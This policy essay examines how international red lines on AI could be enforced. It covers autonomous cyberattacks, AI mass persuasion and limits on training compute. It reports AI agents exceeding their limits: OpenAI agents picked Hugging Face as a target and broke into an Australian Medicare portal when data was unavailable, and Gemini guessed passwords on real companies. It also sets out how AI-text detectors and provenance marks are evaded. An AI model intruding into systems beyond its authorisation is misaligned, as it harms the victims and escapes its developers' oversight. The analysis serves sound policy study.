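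OpenAI's staff had set the agents a hacking exercise and reduced their safeguards, but they did not know that the agents had chosen Hugging Face as a target.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only what happened between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI had missed warning signs before then, which shows that a developer can hold the decisive evidence for weeks without understanding it. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), one OpenAI team noticed agents reaching the internet without permission in late May, but the managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp what this meant.

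### The Medicare portal

The Australian case was worse because the victim did not notice the intrusion. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. When it could not get some of the data, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patient records.

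OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August while reviewing its models' past activity, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), citing emails and texts tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI told Services Australia, the Australian agency responsible, on 10 September. This was just under 83 days after the breach, which happened early on 19 June in Australia. The usual figure of 84 days mixes time zones.

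OpenAI emailed its warning to an inbox for public tip-offs, where nobody read it for almost 36 hours. Services Australia did not confirm until 15 September that the portal had the weakness OpenAI described. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, Australian time, and said investigators would also ask why government systems had not detected it (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)).

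The delays in discovering and reporting the breach have different remedies. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI took 54 days to discover the breach and another 30 to report it, and told the Australian government that the second delay was due to "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, have acknowledged to Australia's parliament that they decide for themselves whether to report such breaches. They said they would welcome a law requiring them to do so, and Albanese plans to introduce one in 2027 (The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*).

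If the law had required developers to report a breach within three days of discovering it, Australia would have heard about the Medicare breach after 57 days instead of 84. To shorten the 54 days before discovery, developers would have to monitor their running agents more closely, or victims would have to get better at noticing them.

### Google's test and the lags compared

In May 2026, Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during a hacking exercise run by Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for security risks. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the exercise involved a fictional company with the same name as a real one, and that the model had internet access by mistake. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used credentials it found online in the other two. Google says the model stopped by itself each time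 and does not consider the incidents misalignment, meaning a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend.

Irregular says it told the developers concerned in late July. Google says it detected the incidents that month, but it confirmed them publicly only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal reported them (The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test*). Google informed the three companies but has not named them, so outsiders can't ask whether any of them had noticed the incidents.

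Irregular also confirmed that breaches disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had the same cause. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that people had mistaken one supplier's badly configured test for four developers separately losing control of their models. That correction is fair, but it means people can know which model broke in and still disagree about who was at fault. Google trained the model, Irregular ran the test, and a source told Axios that Irregular and the developers had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards.

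The table compares these incidents with an espionage campaign from 2025 and with NotPetya, a destructive attack from 2017 that did not involve AI.

| Incident | Who noticed first | Days until noticed | Who publicly named the culprit | Days until named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 11 July 2026 | The victim | 2–5 | OpenAI | 10 |
| Medicare portal, 18 June 2026 | OpenAI | 54 | Australia, after OpenAI told it | 98 |
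| Three companies, May 2026 | Irregular or Google | Roughly 50–90 | Google, after a press report | 110–140 |
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Anthropic | Unknown | Anthropic | About 60 after detection |
| NotPetya, 27 June 2017 | The victims | 0 | Britain and the United States | 233 |

The three incidents from 2026 were accidents, and those responsible helped to solve them. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face without having been accused of anything, and Australia might still not know about the Medicare breach if OpenAI had kept quiet. A government that had ordered either attack would not have come forward. Hugging Face knew on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it but not who was responsible, and without OpenAI's records it would probably have learned no more.

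The sample is also badly skewed because it contains only incidents that a developer, a contractor or a victim noticed and then disclosed, or that a journalist uncovered. Nobody outside the companies knows how many similar intrusions their reviews missed.

### Attackers who wanted to stay hidden

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A few of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. It estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

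Anthropic could make that estimate because the hackers used its service and their instructions passed through its servers. It detected the campaign in mid-September, investigated for about ten days, closed the accounts and warned the affected organisations. Some security researchers complained that it had not published the technical details they needed to check its conclusions. Outsiders had to trust Anthropic about who the attackers were and how much the AI had done.

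A state that learned from this would use an open-weight model on its own computers. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 because commercial models had blocked its requests, but running the model itself also meant that no data from the attack left its systems. An attacker's data would stay on its own systems too, so no developer could see what it was doing.

Identifying the model would not identify the attacker either. In the campaign that Anthropic described, a group it linked to China used an American model. If the agents at Hugging Face had turned out to be running on GLM-5.2, that would not have shown that China sent them, because anyone can download that model.

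AI agents may also weaken some of the clues that investigators rely on. Working hours that match a time zone, mistakes typical of speakers of one language, and previously used tools can all help identify a hacking group. An agent can work around the clock, write in any language and produce new tools for each attack. But agents may also be careless in ways that people are not. OpenAI's agents left many traces, though they were not trying to conceal who owned them.

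NotPetya is a better guide to how long it takes to blame a state that denies responsibility. On 27 June 2017 the malware spread through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program and then from computer to computer by itself, wiping data. It hit much of Ukraine's government and economy, as well as the Danish shipping company Maersk and the American drugmaker Merck. The White House later put the damage at more than $10 billion.

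Victims of the 2017 NotPetya attack knew within hours that they were under attack, and Ukraine's security service blamed Russia within days. Britain and the United States did not publicly blame Russia until 15 February 2018, nearly eight months after the attack. Russia denied responsibility. Investigation probably doesn't explain the whole delay, since the CIA had reportedly reached the same conclusion by November 2017. Governments also need time to decide whether to reveal what they know, to persuade allies to join them and to prepare a response.

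Attribution can take less than 233 days when a government wants it to. The United States blamed North Korea for the hack of Sony Pictures 25 days after the company discovered it in November 2014. But even 25 days would be too slow to stop an attack that spreads in an afternoon.

The United States responded to NotPetya with sanctions in March 2018 and charged six Russian intelligence officers in October 2020, but it could not arrest them. In terms of the deterrence formula, detection was certain and attribution eventually became quite strong, but the punishment was small compared with the damage Russia had done.

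### Autonomy, target or effect

Which incidents breach a red line on cyberattacks depends heavily on its wording. It could forbid attacks that an AI system carries out by itself, attacks on certain targets, or attacks that cause a certain amount of harm. IDAIS's red line combines autonomy with serious harm.

| Incident | Did the attack run without human direction? | Did it hit a government or essential service? | Did it cause serious harm? |
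|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Yes, according to OpenAI | Probably not | Not as far as anyone knows |
| Medicare portal | Yes, according to OpenAI | Yes | Not as far as anyone knows |
| Three companies | Partly, since the test called for hacking | Unknown | Not as far as anyone knows |
| Espionage campaign | Mostly, with people making key decisions | Some targets were government agencies | Unknown |
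| NotPetya | Yes, once released | Yes | Yes |
| **Who can check** | The developer or attacker | The victim | The victim |

A line based on autonomy is open to the objection that nobody has defined how much autonomy crosses it. In the espionage campaign, the AI did most of the work, but people picked the targets and approved important steps. In the attack on Hugging Face, people assigned the exercise, but the agents picked the target. A drafter could reasonably call one or both attacks autonomous.

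NotPetya makes "autonomous cyberattack" even harder to define. Its creators could not steer it after they released it, and it reached companies in Russia. If an autonomous attack is any attack that proceeds without human direction, self-spreading software has been carrying them out since the 1980s. The drafters of a ban would need to distinguish an AI agent that chooses its next step from a program that follows fixed instructions, and a victim would then have to prove which of the two had attacked it.

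One possible definition would require a person to approve each target. It would probably permit the espionage campaign and prohibit what happened at Hugging Face, which is at least a clear answer. But the victim can't see whether anyone approved the target. An accused state could produce an officer who claimed to have done so. If he had approved a list of a thousand targets without reading it, the problem would be the same as rubber-stamping in nuclear command.

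A rule based on targets is easier to check, because a victim such as a hospital knows whether it is a protected target. States already have a voluntary version. In 2015 a UN group of experts from twenty countries, including Russia, China and the United States, agreed that states should not knowingly damage another country's critical infrastructure through cyberattacks, and the General Assembly endorsed their report. But the word "knowingly" makes a breach hard to prove, because attacks can hit unintended targets. Gemini entered real companies because one had the same name as a fictional one, and NotPetya's creators may not have meant to hit Maersk. If the rule covered whatever an attack hits, the victim would not have to prove what the attacker intended.

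The third option is to ban effects, such as power cuts above a certain size or losses above a certain amount. This answers the objection about autonomy, because a victim can count its losses without showing whether a person, an agent or a simple program caused them. The victim would still need to establish who was responsible, but nobody would have to hand over a model's instructions to prove a breach.

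This reply works, but a ban on effects would cover every sufficiently harmful cyberattack, so it would no longer be specifically about AI. It would also resemble the 2015 commitment, which did not prevent NotPetya two years later. Clear wording makes a breach easier to recognise, but other governments may still not respond, as the victims of gas attacks found.

A rule on effects also applies only once those effects occur. In February 2024 American agencies warned that a Chinese state-sponsored group had hidden in the networks of essential services, in some cases for at least five years, apparently so it could disrupt them in a future conflict. The group would not have broken a ban on damage until it disrupted those services. Based on what is publicly known, the incidents of 2026 would not have broken such a ban either, even though OpenAI itself called the attack on Hugging Face a "warning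 shot".

For accidents like these, governments could put a duty on developers instead. The Australian government's review recommended that the government consider compulsory reporting of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents within a fixed time. The review also led the government to examine a "failure to prevent" offence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Australia has had an offence of this kind for foreign bribery since 2024. A company is guilty if someone working for it pays a bribe, unless it can show that it had adequate procedures to prevent this. Prosecutors don't have to prove that its managers intended the crime. A similar law for AI agents would make the developer prove that it had taken precautions, which is appropriate when the developer holds nearly all the evidence.

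An international ban on autonomous cyberattacks would need states to promise to police their companies, because a private company's accident is not normally an act of its government. For example, the intrusion by OpenAI's agent into Australia's Medicare portal was not an attack by the United States. A treaty could oblige each state to make its developers keep records of what their agents do, report intrusions quickly and let investigators from the victim's country see the relevant logs. This would do little against a government's own hackers, but it could help a victim learn within days that an intrusion was an accident, before it accused another government of ordering it.

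## AI-enabled mass persuasion

People who read a persuasive post can rarely show that anything improper happened, whereas the victim of a cyberattack can at least show that somebody entered its computers without permission. Advertisers, charities and political parties try to change minds all the time, and they may use AI to do it. A red line against AI-enabled mass persuasion has to separate forbidden persuasion from this ordinary kind, but readers mostly can't see the features that would distinguish the two.

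### What the line would forbid

The Global Call would forbid manipulating large populations with a system that is more persuasive than human experts. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as manipulation. Scale, a hidden source and government involvement are often harmless, though critics of AI persuasion usually object to one of them. A health ministry that promotes vaccination through a chatbot is a government persuading people at scale, and a blogger with a pen name hides who is writing.

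OpenAI bans accounts that it links to covert influence operations, which its report *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines as "deceptive attempts to manipulate public opinion or influence political outcomes" by people who hide their identity or intentions. This definition includes a company that invents grassroots supporters, but not a state broadcaster that openly publishes thousands of AI-written articles. It also doesn't mention AI. To turn it into an AI red line between states, a drafter would have to add that AI wrote the messages and that a government was responsible, and an accuser would also have to prove both.

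### How well AI persuades

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on the Global Call's capability test. It reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The first three were about British policy. Each participant rated a policy position on a 100-point scale, chatted by text with either a human persuader or an AI model, then rated the position again. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was human.

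The AI models competed against strong human persuaders, including winners of an online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters and professional canvassers. They prepared in advance and competed for cash prizes. In the first two experiments, the AI models moved opinions by an average of 13.9 points more than the control conversation. The debaters moved opinions 6 points less than the AI models did. After coaching, which included practice against the AI that had beaten them, the debaters were still about 4 points behind.

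The AI seems to have been more persuasive than the debaters mainly because it gave people more information. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters, and its checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

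The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and Claude by 21.3 pence.

The effects faded, however. In September 2026, 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated their opinions again, most of them about ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither showed a lasting effect on a new donation decision.

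These conditions were also unusually favourable to a persuader. Participants were paid volunteers who spent a median of 14 minutes discussing policy with a stranger, which few voters would do for a political campaign. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the number of people who see a message can matter more than how persuasive it is. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) supports this. It describes a single batch of AI-written posts, some of which got tens of thousands of views and others almost none, apparently depending on how popular the posting account was.

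Even so, the experiments probably satisfy the Global Call's capability test for written conversation, and they used ordinary commercial models. The test therefore no longer separates a dangerous system from a normal chatbot, so a breach depends on how somebody uses the system.

### The Reddit experiment

A team from the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who did not know they were in an experiment. The team chose r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who finds a reply convincing awards it a "delta".

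According to the team's abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a program picked suitable new posts and assigned each at random to one of three kinds of reply. Generic replies used only the post. Personalised replies also used the author's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model guessed from up to 100 earlier posts and comments. For the third kind, the researchers trained a model on comments that had won deltas. The system drafted 16 replies, a model picked the best in a knockout tournament, and an account posted the winner after a random delay of at least ten minutes. A researcher checked each comment for harmful content.

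Between November 2024 and March 2025, the accounts replied to 1,061 posts. Personalised replies won a delta 18 percent of the time, generic replies 17 percent, and replies from the specially trained model 9 percent. The rate for human replies was 3 percent. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* gives a total of more than 1,700 comments, which presumably includes follow-up replies in the same discussions. The accounts earned 137 deltas, according to The Decoder.

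The rates are less reliable than they look. The researchers left out deleted posts, which reduced the total from 1,061 to 478, and people who delete a post may differ from people who award a delta. Everyone on the forum had also asked to hear opposing arguments. Some accounts used false identities. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) lists personas including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. These personas may have persuaded readers through claims of personal experience that a truthful AI could not have made.

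According to the abstract, no user suggested that an AI had written the comments, even though the forum bans AI comments and its users look for weaknesses in arguments. Users found out on 26 April 2025, more than five months after the experiment began, when the moderators published what the researchers had told them.

Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* reports that Reddit removed 21 of the 34 accounts the researchers later disclosed, though the order of events is unclear. 404 Media reported that Reddit's chief legal officer told users the company had not known about the research beforehand. Reddit apparently could tell that many of the accounts were fake without learning that they belonged to one experiment or that a Swiss university was running it.

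Soon after the researchers identified themselves, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, Reddit announced legal demands, and the team abandoned publication. But these were academics with an employer and an ethics committee. A government agency doing the same thing would not have confessed, and the forum might never have learned what happened.

### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

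In mid-October 2025 a ChatGPT user asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. The plan included negative comments from fake accounts, complaints to Japanese politicians from invented foreign residents, and accusations of far-right sympathies. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same operation, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

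The user's own reports exposed the campaign. OpenAI's investigators searched for a hashtag from the status report, meaning "right-wing symbiont", and found it on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv, on accounts that mostly dated from late October. One X account that used the hashtag had spent January insulting a well-known Chinese dissident. Other reports by the user described a scheme to spread false news of the death of another dissident, Jie Lijian. Voice of America had described just such a hoax in 2023.

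OpenAI linked the user to Chinese law enforcement and described an effort with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. Outsiders can look for the hashtag, but they have to trust OpenAI about who the user was. The posts did not appear to come from OpenAI's models. The user's status reports mentioned Chinese open-weight models running on the operation's own computers. If he had also written the reports with one of those models, OpenAI would have had no record of the operation.

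The campaign also failed. No version of its YouTube video had more than four views by late November, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108. According to the user, platforms removed almost 200 of its accounts within days. A ban limited to large-scale persuasion would arguably not have covered the campaign.

A Russian operation that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 was more successful, but mostly through old-fashioned deception. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the operators posed as a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Polish news outlet covered one event, and a Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country.

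The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for their superiors, and those reports helped expose them. OpenAI rated the operation five on a six-level scale of impact, the highest rating it had given, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. AI produced only a small part of the operation's material, so a rule against AI-written persuasion might not have applied to its most effective tactic. The reports are also unreliable evidence of what the operation did, because the operators asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could falsely take credit for.

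### Why detectors flag so many people

A platform that doesn't have the operators' paperwork could run every post through a detector that estimates whether an AI wrote it. If AI-written posts were rare, even an accurate detector would mostly flag posts written by people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform carries a million posts, AI wrote 0.5 percent of them, and the detector catches 95 percent of AI posts and wrongly flags 1 percent of human ones. It would flag 4,750 AI posts and 9,950 human ones.

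| | Posts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Written by AI | 5,000 | 4,750 |
| Written by people | 995,000 | 9,950 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 14,700 |

Only 4,750 of the 14,700 flagged posts, or about 32 percent, are AI-made. The detector rarely flags a human post by mistake, but most of the flagged posts are human because human posts outnumber AI-made ones 199 to 1.

Investigators can reduce the problem by judging accounts instead of posts. Suppose 0.5 percent of a million accounts are AI-run, every account has ten posts, and the platform flags an account only if the detector flags at least three of them. If the detector's errors were independent, the platform would flag about 1 human account in 9,000, and roughly 98 percent of the flagged accounts would be AI-run. But the errors wouldn't be independent, because someone whose ordinary prose resembles a chatbot's will set off the detector repeatedly.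 For example, OpenAI named one Chinese network "Nine—emdash line" partly after the long dashes in its AI-written posts, but many people also use long dashes.

As AI writing becomes more common, more of the posts that detectors flag will be AI-made, but flags will be less useful for finding covert campaigns. If AI wrote 20 percent of the million posts, about 96 percent of flagged posts would be AI-made. Most would come from people who wanted help with their grammar or a quicker way to advertise a shop. If one AI post in a thousand belonged to a covert campaign, only 190 of the 198,000 flagged posts would come from the campaign.

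False accusations also do harm, and a hostile government can arrange them. The Chinese user claimed that operators had provoked the dissident Hui Bo into arguing on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. OpenAI could not confirm this, but it found that X had restricted his account. A stricter system for removing suspected propaganda would give such operators another way to silence critics.

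### Public messages and private evidence

Anyone can read a public post, but the facts that would make it a breach are in private records. The developer or the operator knows whether a program wrote the post, and the platform can see whether accounts share devices or network addresses. Usually only the operator and its client know who paid.

| Case | How outsiders learned of AI's role | How they learned the accounts were connected | What they learned about the sponsor |
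|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit experiment | The researchers disclosed it | The researchers listed the accounts | The researchers named their university |
| Takaichi campaign | Status reports in ChatGPT, and labels on some images | Status reports, then a shared hashtag | OpenAI linked the user to Chinese police |
| Russian campaign in Latin America | ChatGPT records | Internal reports in ChatGPT | Russian origin, but no named operator |
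| Iranian articles | ChatGPT records | ChatGPT records | Probably a hired firm, client unknown |

The Iranian operation invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles with about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet was the American site Daily Kos, where anyone can post in the community section without review. But KJZZ reports that Middle East Monitor, a British site with its own submissions process, published at least 21 articles by four of the invented journalists. Fifteen months is far longer than an election campaign, so exposure this slow would often come after the vote.

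Persuasion in private conversation would be even harder to observe, because it would leave no public post to examine. The strongest effects that Hackenburg and colleagues measured came from one-to-one chats. A campaign that sent personal messages to a million voters might give each voter a different argument, and no outsider would see all the messages.

### What could make breaches easier to prove

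Provenance marks are meant to show that a machine made something. A developer can attach a signed record to an image, or make a language model slightly favour certain words according to a secret key. Anyone with the key can then test a text for the pattern. But short posts contain too few words for a reliable test, and rewriting a text weakens the pattern. An operator who runs an open-weight model can leave the mark out.

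A mark would also show only that AI was used, which matters less than who is behind the content. One Pixiv account in the Takaichi campaign labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, which complied with any labelling rule but did not reveal who was behind them. Labels don't seem to protect readers either, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite an experiment in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

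Access to platform data would help more with detecting coordination. The EU's Digital Services Act already lets approved researchers request internal data from the largest platforms. With sign-up times and network addresses, they could look for groups of accounts that one operator controls, whether people or programs write the posts. Small public disclosures can help too. CNA reports that location information on a platform placed the accounts of at least one supposed Western journalist in Iran, though operators can disguise their location. Open access to all platform data would be a bad idea, because it could help a government find an anonymous dissident.

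Reports from AI developers have exposed the most so far. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes another Chinese network whose work reports, written with ChatGPT, revealed how it tried to avoid exposure. Even a little use of AI can expose a campaign. In the Russian campaign that OpenAI described in August 2026, ChatGPT wrote only promotional posts, but they led OpenAI to a fake research institute. The operators had published copied academic articles under the institute's name. Investigators checked 36 articles and found that 34 came from elsewhere.

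This source of evidence may not last. It depends on operators using an American company's chatbot for their office work, and the next group learns from each published report not to. Developers also report voluntarily and choose what to publish. Legal duties to keep records and report promptly, like those suggested for cyberattacks, would help, and an independent examiner who saw the evidence could make accusations easier to believe. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the danger that developers might influence public opinion themselves by deciding which positions their models will argue for. The legal duties would do less about this, because the suspected developer would hold the records.

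A narrower rule might be easier to enforce. States could promise not to impersonate another country's public bodies, with or without AI. Peru's real education authority could have said within a day that it never wrote to the schools. The rule would miss the invented Iranian journalists, because no real person exists to deny having written their articles. And although the Peruvian authority could prove the forgery, it would still have needed OpenAI's records to link the forgery to Russia.

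## Training past a capability threshold

A covert persuasion campaign can run from a few laptops, but training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and as much electricity as a small town. A red line against training past a threshold would therefore apply to work done at a physical site, as the ban on chemical production did. Whether outsiders could find the site depends largely on where the drafters set the threshold, because a smaller site, which is harder to find, is enough to cross a lower one.

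### Why drafters would count operations

People who want this red line worry about what a model can do, so the obvious rule would limit capability directly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a treaty, drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that limits training compute instead. Scher and colleagues say they would have preferred to limit capability, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. If a rule applied only after training, someone could already have used or stolen the model.

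Developers can estimate training compute in advance. A common rule of thumb is to multiply six by the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) active at one time and by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.48 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), close to the 3 × 10²⁴ that Scher and colleagues report.

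Compute also leaves physical evidence. A chip can do only so many operations per second, so a large run needs many chips, a long time or both. An inspector who knows how many chips a site has and how long they have been running can calculate the maximum amount of training done there, even without understanding the model.

Arms control has used numerical limits like this before, but governments can get the measurements wrong. Scher and colleagues cite the precedent of a 1974 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. American officials estimated the size of Soviet tests from seismic waves, and in the 1980s they accused the Soviet Union of likely breaches. Seismologists traced the high estimates largely to the rock beneath the Soviet test site, which carried the waves better than the rock in Nevada.

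### Four proposed limits

In *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Koopmanschap and Barten compared proposals for international AI agreements and asked whether anyone could enforce them. Four of the proposals set a compute limit above which training would be illegal: the draft treaty and three from 2025, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al.), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al.), and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre).

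| Proposal | Training banned above | Licence or monitoring above | Computing speed banned above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | (none) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | (none) | (none) |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP per second |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP per second |

The strictest limit is a thousand times lower than the loosest, and developers had already exceeded it. By mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues, between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download some of them. A company would break the law by training a new model comparable to one that is freely available. Scher and colleagues accept this because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and because better algorithms will produce more powerful models from the same amount of training.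 Since they can't recall the models already released, they limit further training of those to 10²³ FLOP.

Miotti and colleagues would also cap how fast a group of connected chips may compute, at 10¹⁹ operations per second, and Aguirre would cap it at 10²⁰. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 990 trillion operations per second, so the caps correspond to roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. Capping speed in effect caps the size of a site, which outsiders can estimate from the building and its power supply without knowing what the chips are doing. The caps would also slow training. Even at full speed, a site at Aguirre's cap would need about four months to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, and one at the cap of Miotti and colleagues would need more than three years.

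### How long a breach would take

Analysts usually convert other AI chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data, so suppose each H100-equivalent does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40 percent of its maximum. Then

training time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10¹⁴)

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 10,000 chips about 289 days (10²⁶ FLOP ÷ (4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds). A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes 1,000 chips about 29 days.

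| H100-equivalents | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 289 days | 8 years | 79 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days |

Breaches of stricter limits are harder to detect because they require fewer chips. A developer would need about 80,000 chips to pass 10²⁷ FLOP within a year, but only about 80 to pass 10²⁴.

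A stricter limit also leaves less time to react, because a shorter run can breach it. Outsiders who need twelve weeks to respond can interrupt a run that lasts 289 days but not one that lasts 29. Inspectors who find a hidden chemical plant can still destroy its stocks, but finding a training site after the run has ended would help less, because the run produces a file that its owner can copy elsewhere before anyone arrives.

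### Finding the building

Satellites can find large data centres quite reliably. Koopmanschap and Barten put the lower limit at about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site that big produces so much heat that its cooling equipment looks out of proportion to the building. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles what hospitals and supermarkets use, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

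The most direct evidence comes from a program that Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built to recognise data centres. It caught every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four is a very small sample, and a program that could find half of all such sites would still miss all four about 6 percent of the time (0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06).

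Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10,000-chip figure rests on a single analysis using open sources. The analysis suggests that outsiders can find sites of that size, but it doesn't establish the smallest site they could find with more effort. Intelligence agencies may already be able to find smaller ones. Scher and colleagues reach a similar ranking by judgement. They expect 100,000 chips to be easy to find and 10,000 probably fairly easy, are unsure about 1,000, and think fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

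Satellites detect a site's heat and size, so the detection limit, measured in H100-equivalents, will rise as chips become more efficient. If a new chip does twice as much work per watt, a 10-megawatt site can hold 20,000 H100-equivalents and finish a training run in half the time. This is one reason the draft treaty would also restrict research into more efficient AI chips.

Electricity records could help, since data centres draw a lot of power at a steady rate. But so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, and there are many ordinary data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. The OPCW's inspectors made about 320 visits a year in the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 17 years. At that rate, visiting 1,325 sites would take about four years, and visiting 30,000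 would take more than ninety.

All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide. If a government were, Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders could not rule out a secret site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site near the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They add that the range is very uncertain because researchers have barely studied concealment. In 289 days, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could pass 10²⁶ FLOP, and one with 100,000 could pass 10²⁷. A determined state might therefore break even the loosest of the four limits in secret, but it would need a far larger site than it would to break the strictest, and would be more likely to be discovered.

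### Tracing the chips

Inspectors could track chips from the factory instead of searching for buildings. Very few companies can make them. Only the Dutch company ASML supplies the machines that print the most advanced circuits, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the advanced processors, and three companies make the specialised memory. Inspectors at these companies' plants could record each new AI chip and follow it to a declared data centre. A government would find it extremely hard to build a secret factory for such chips today.

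If this worked, outsiders would need to search only for chips sold before the agreement. Those hidden chips would also lose value, because AI chips usually last only a few years.

The owners and locations of existing AI chips are only partly known. Epoch AI, a research organisation, counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million, or 78 percent, to the company that owned them. Of the rest, about 1.1 million were in China, and 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. Epoch AI linked only 15 percent of the chips to particular facilities, though it searched only the largest sites.

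Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That would be enough to fill a hundred sites with 10,000 chips each. Most of the untraced chips are probably doing ordinary work for companies that don't publish their purchases. But with so many unaccounted for, counting chips could not currently show that no secret project exists.

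Export controls give some idea of how tracking chips might go. In November 2026 the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to many buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. According to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*, the aim was to close routes through which smuggled chips had been reaching China. The United States has controlled exports of these chips since 2022 and is still finding new gaps. A treaty could do better, but only if the buyer's government sincerely helped.

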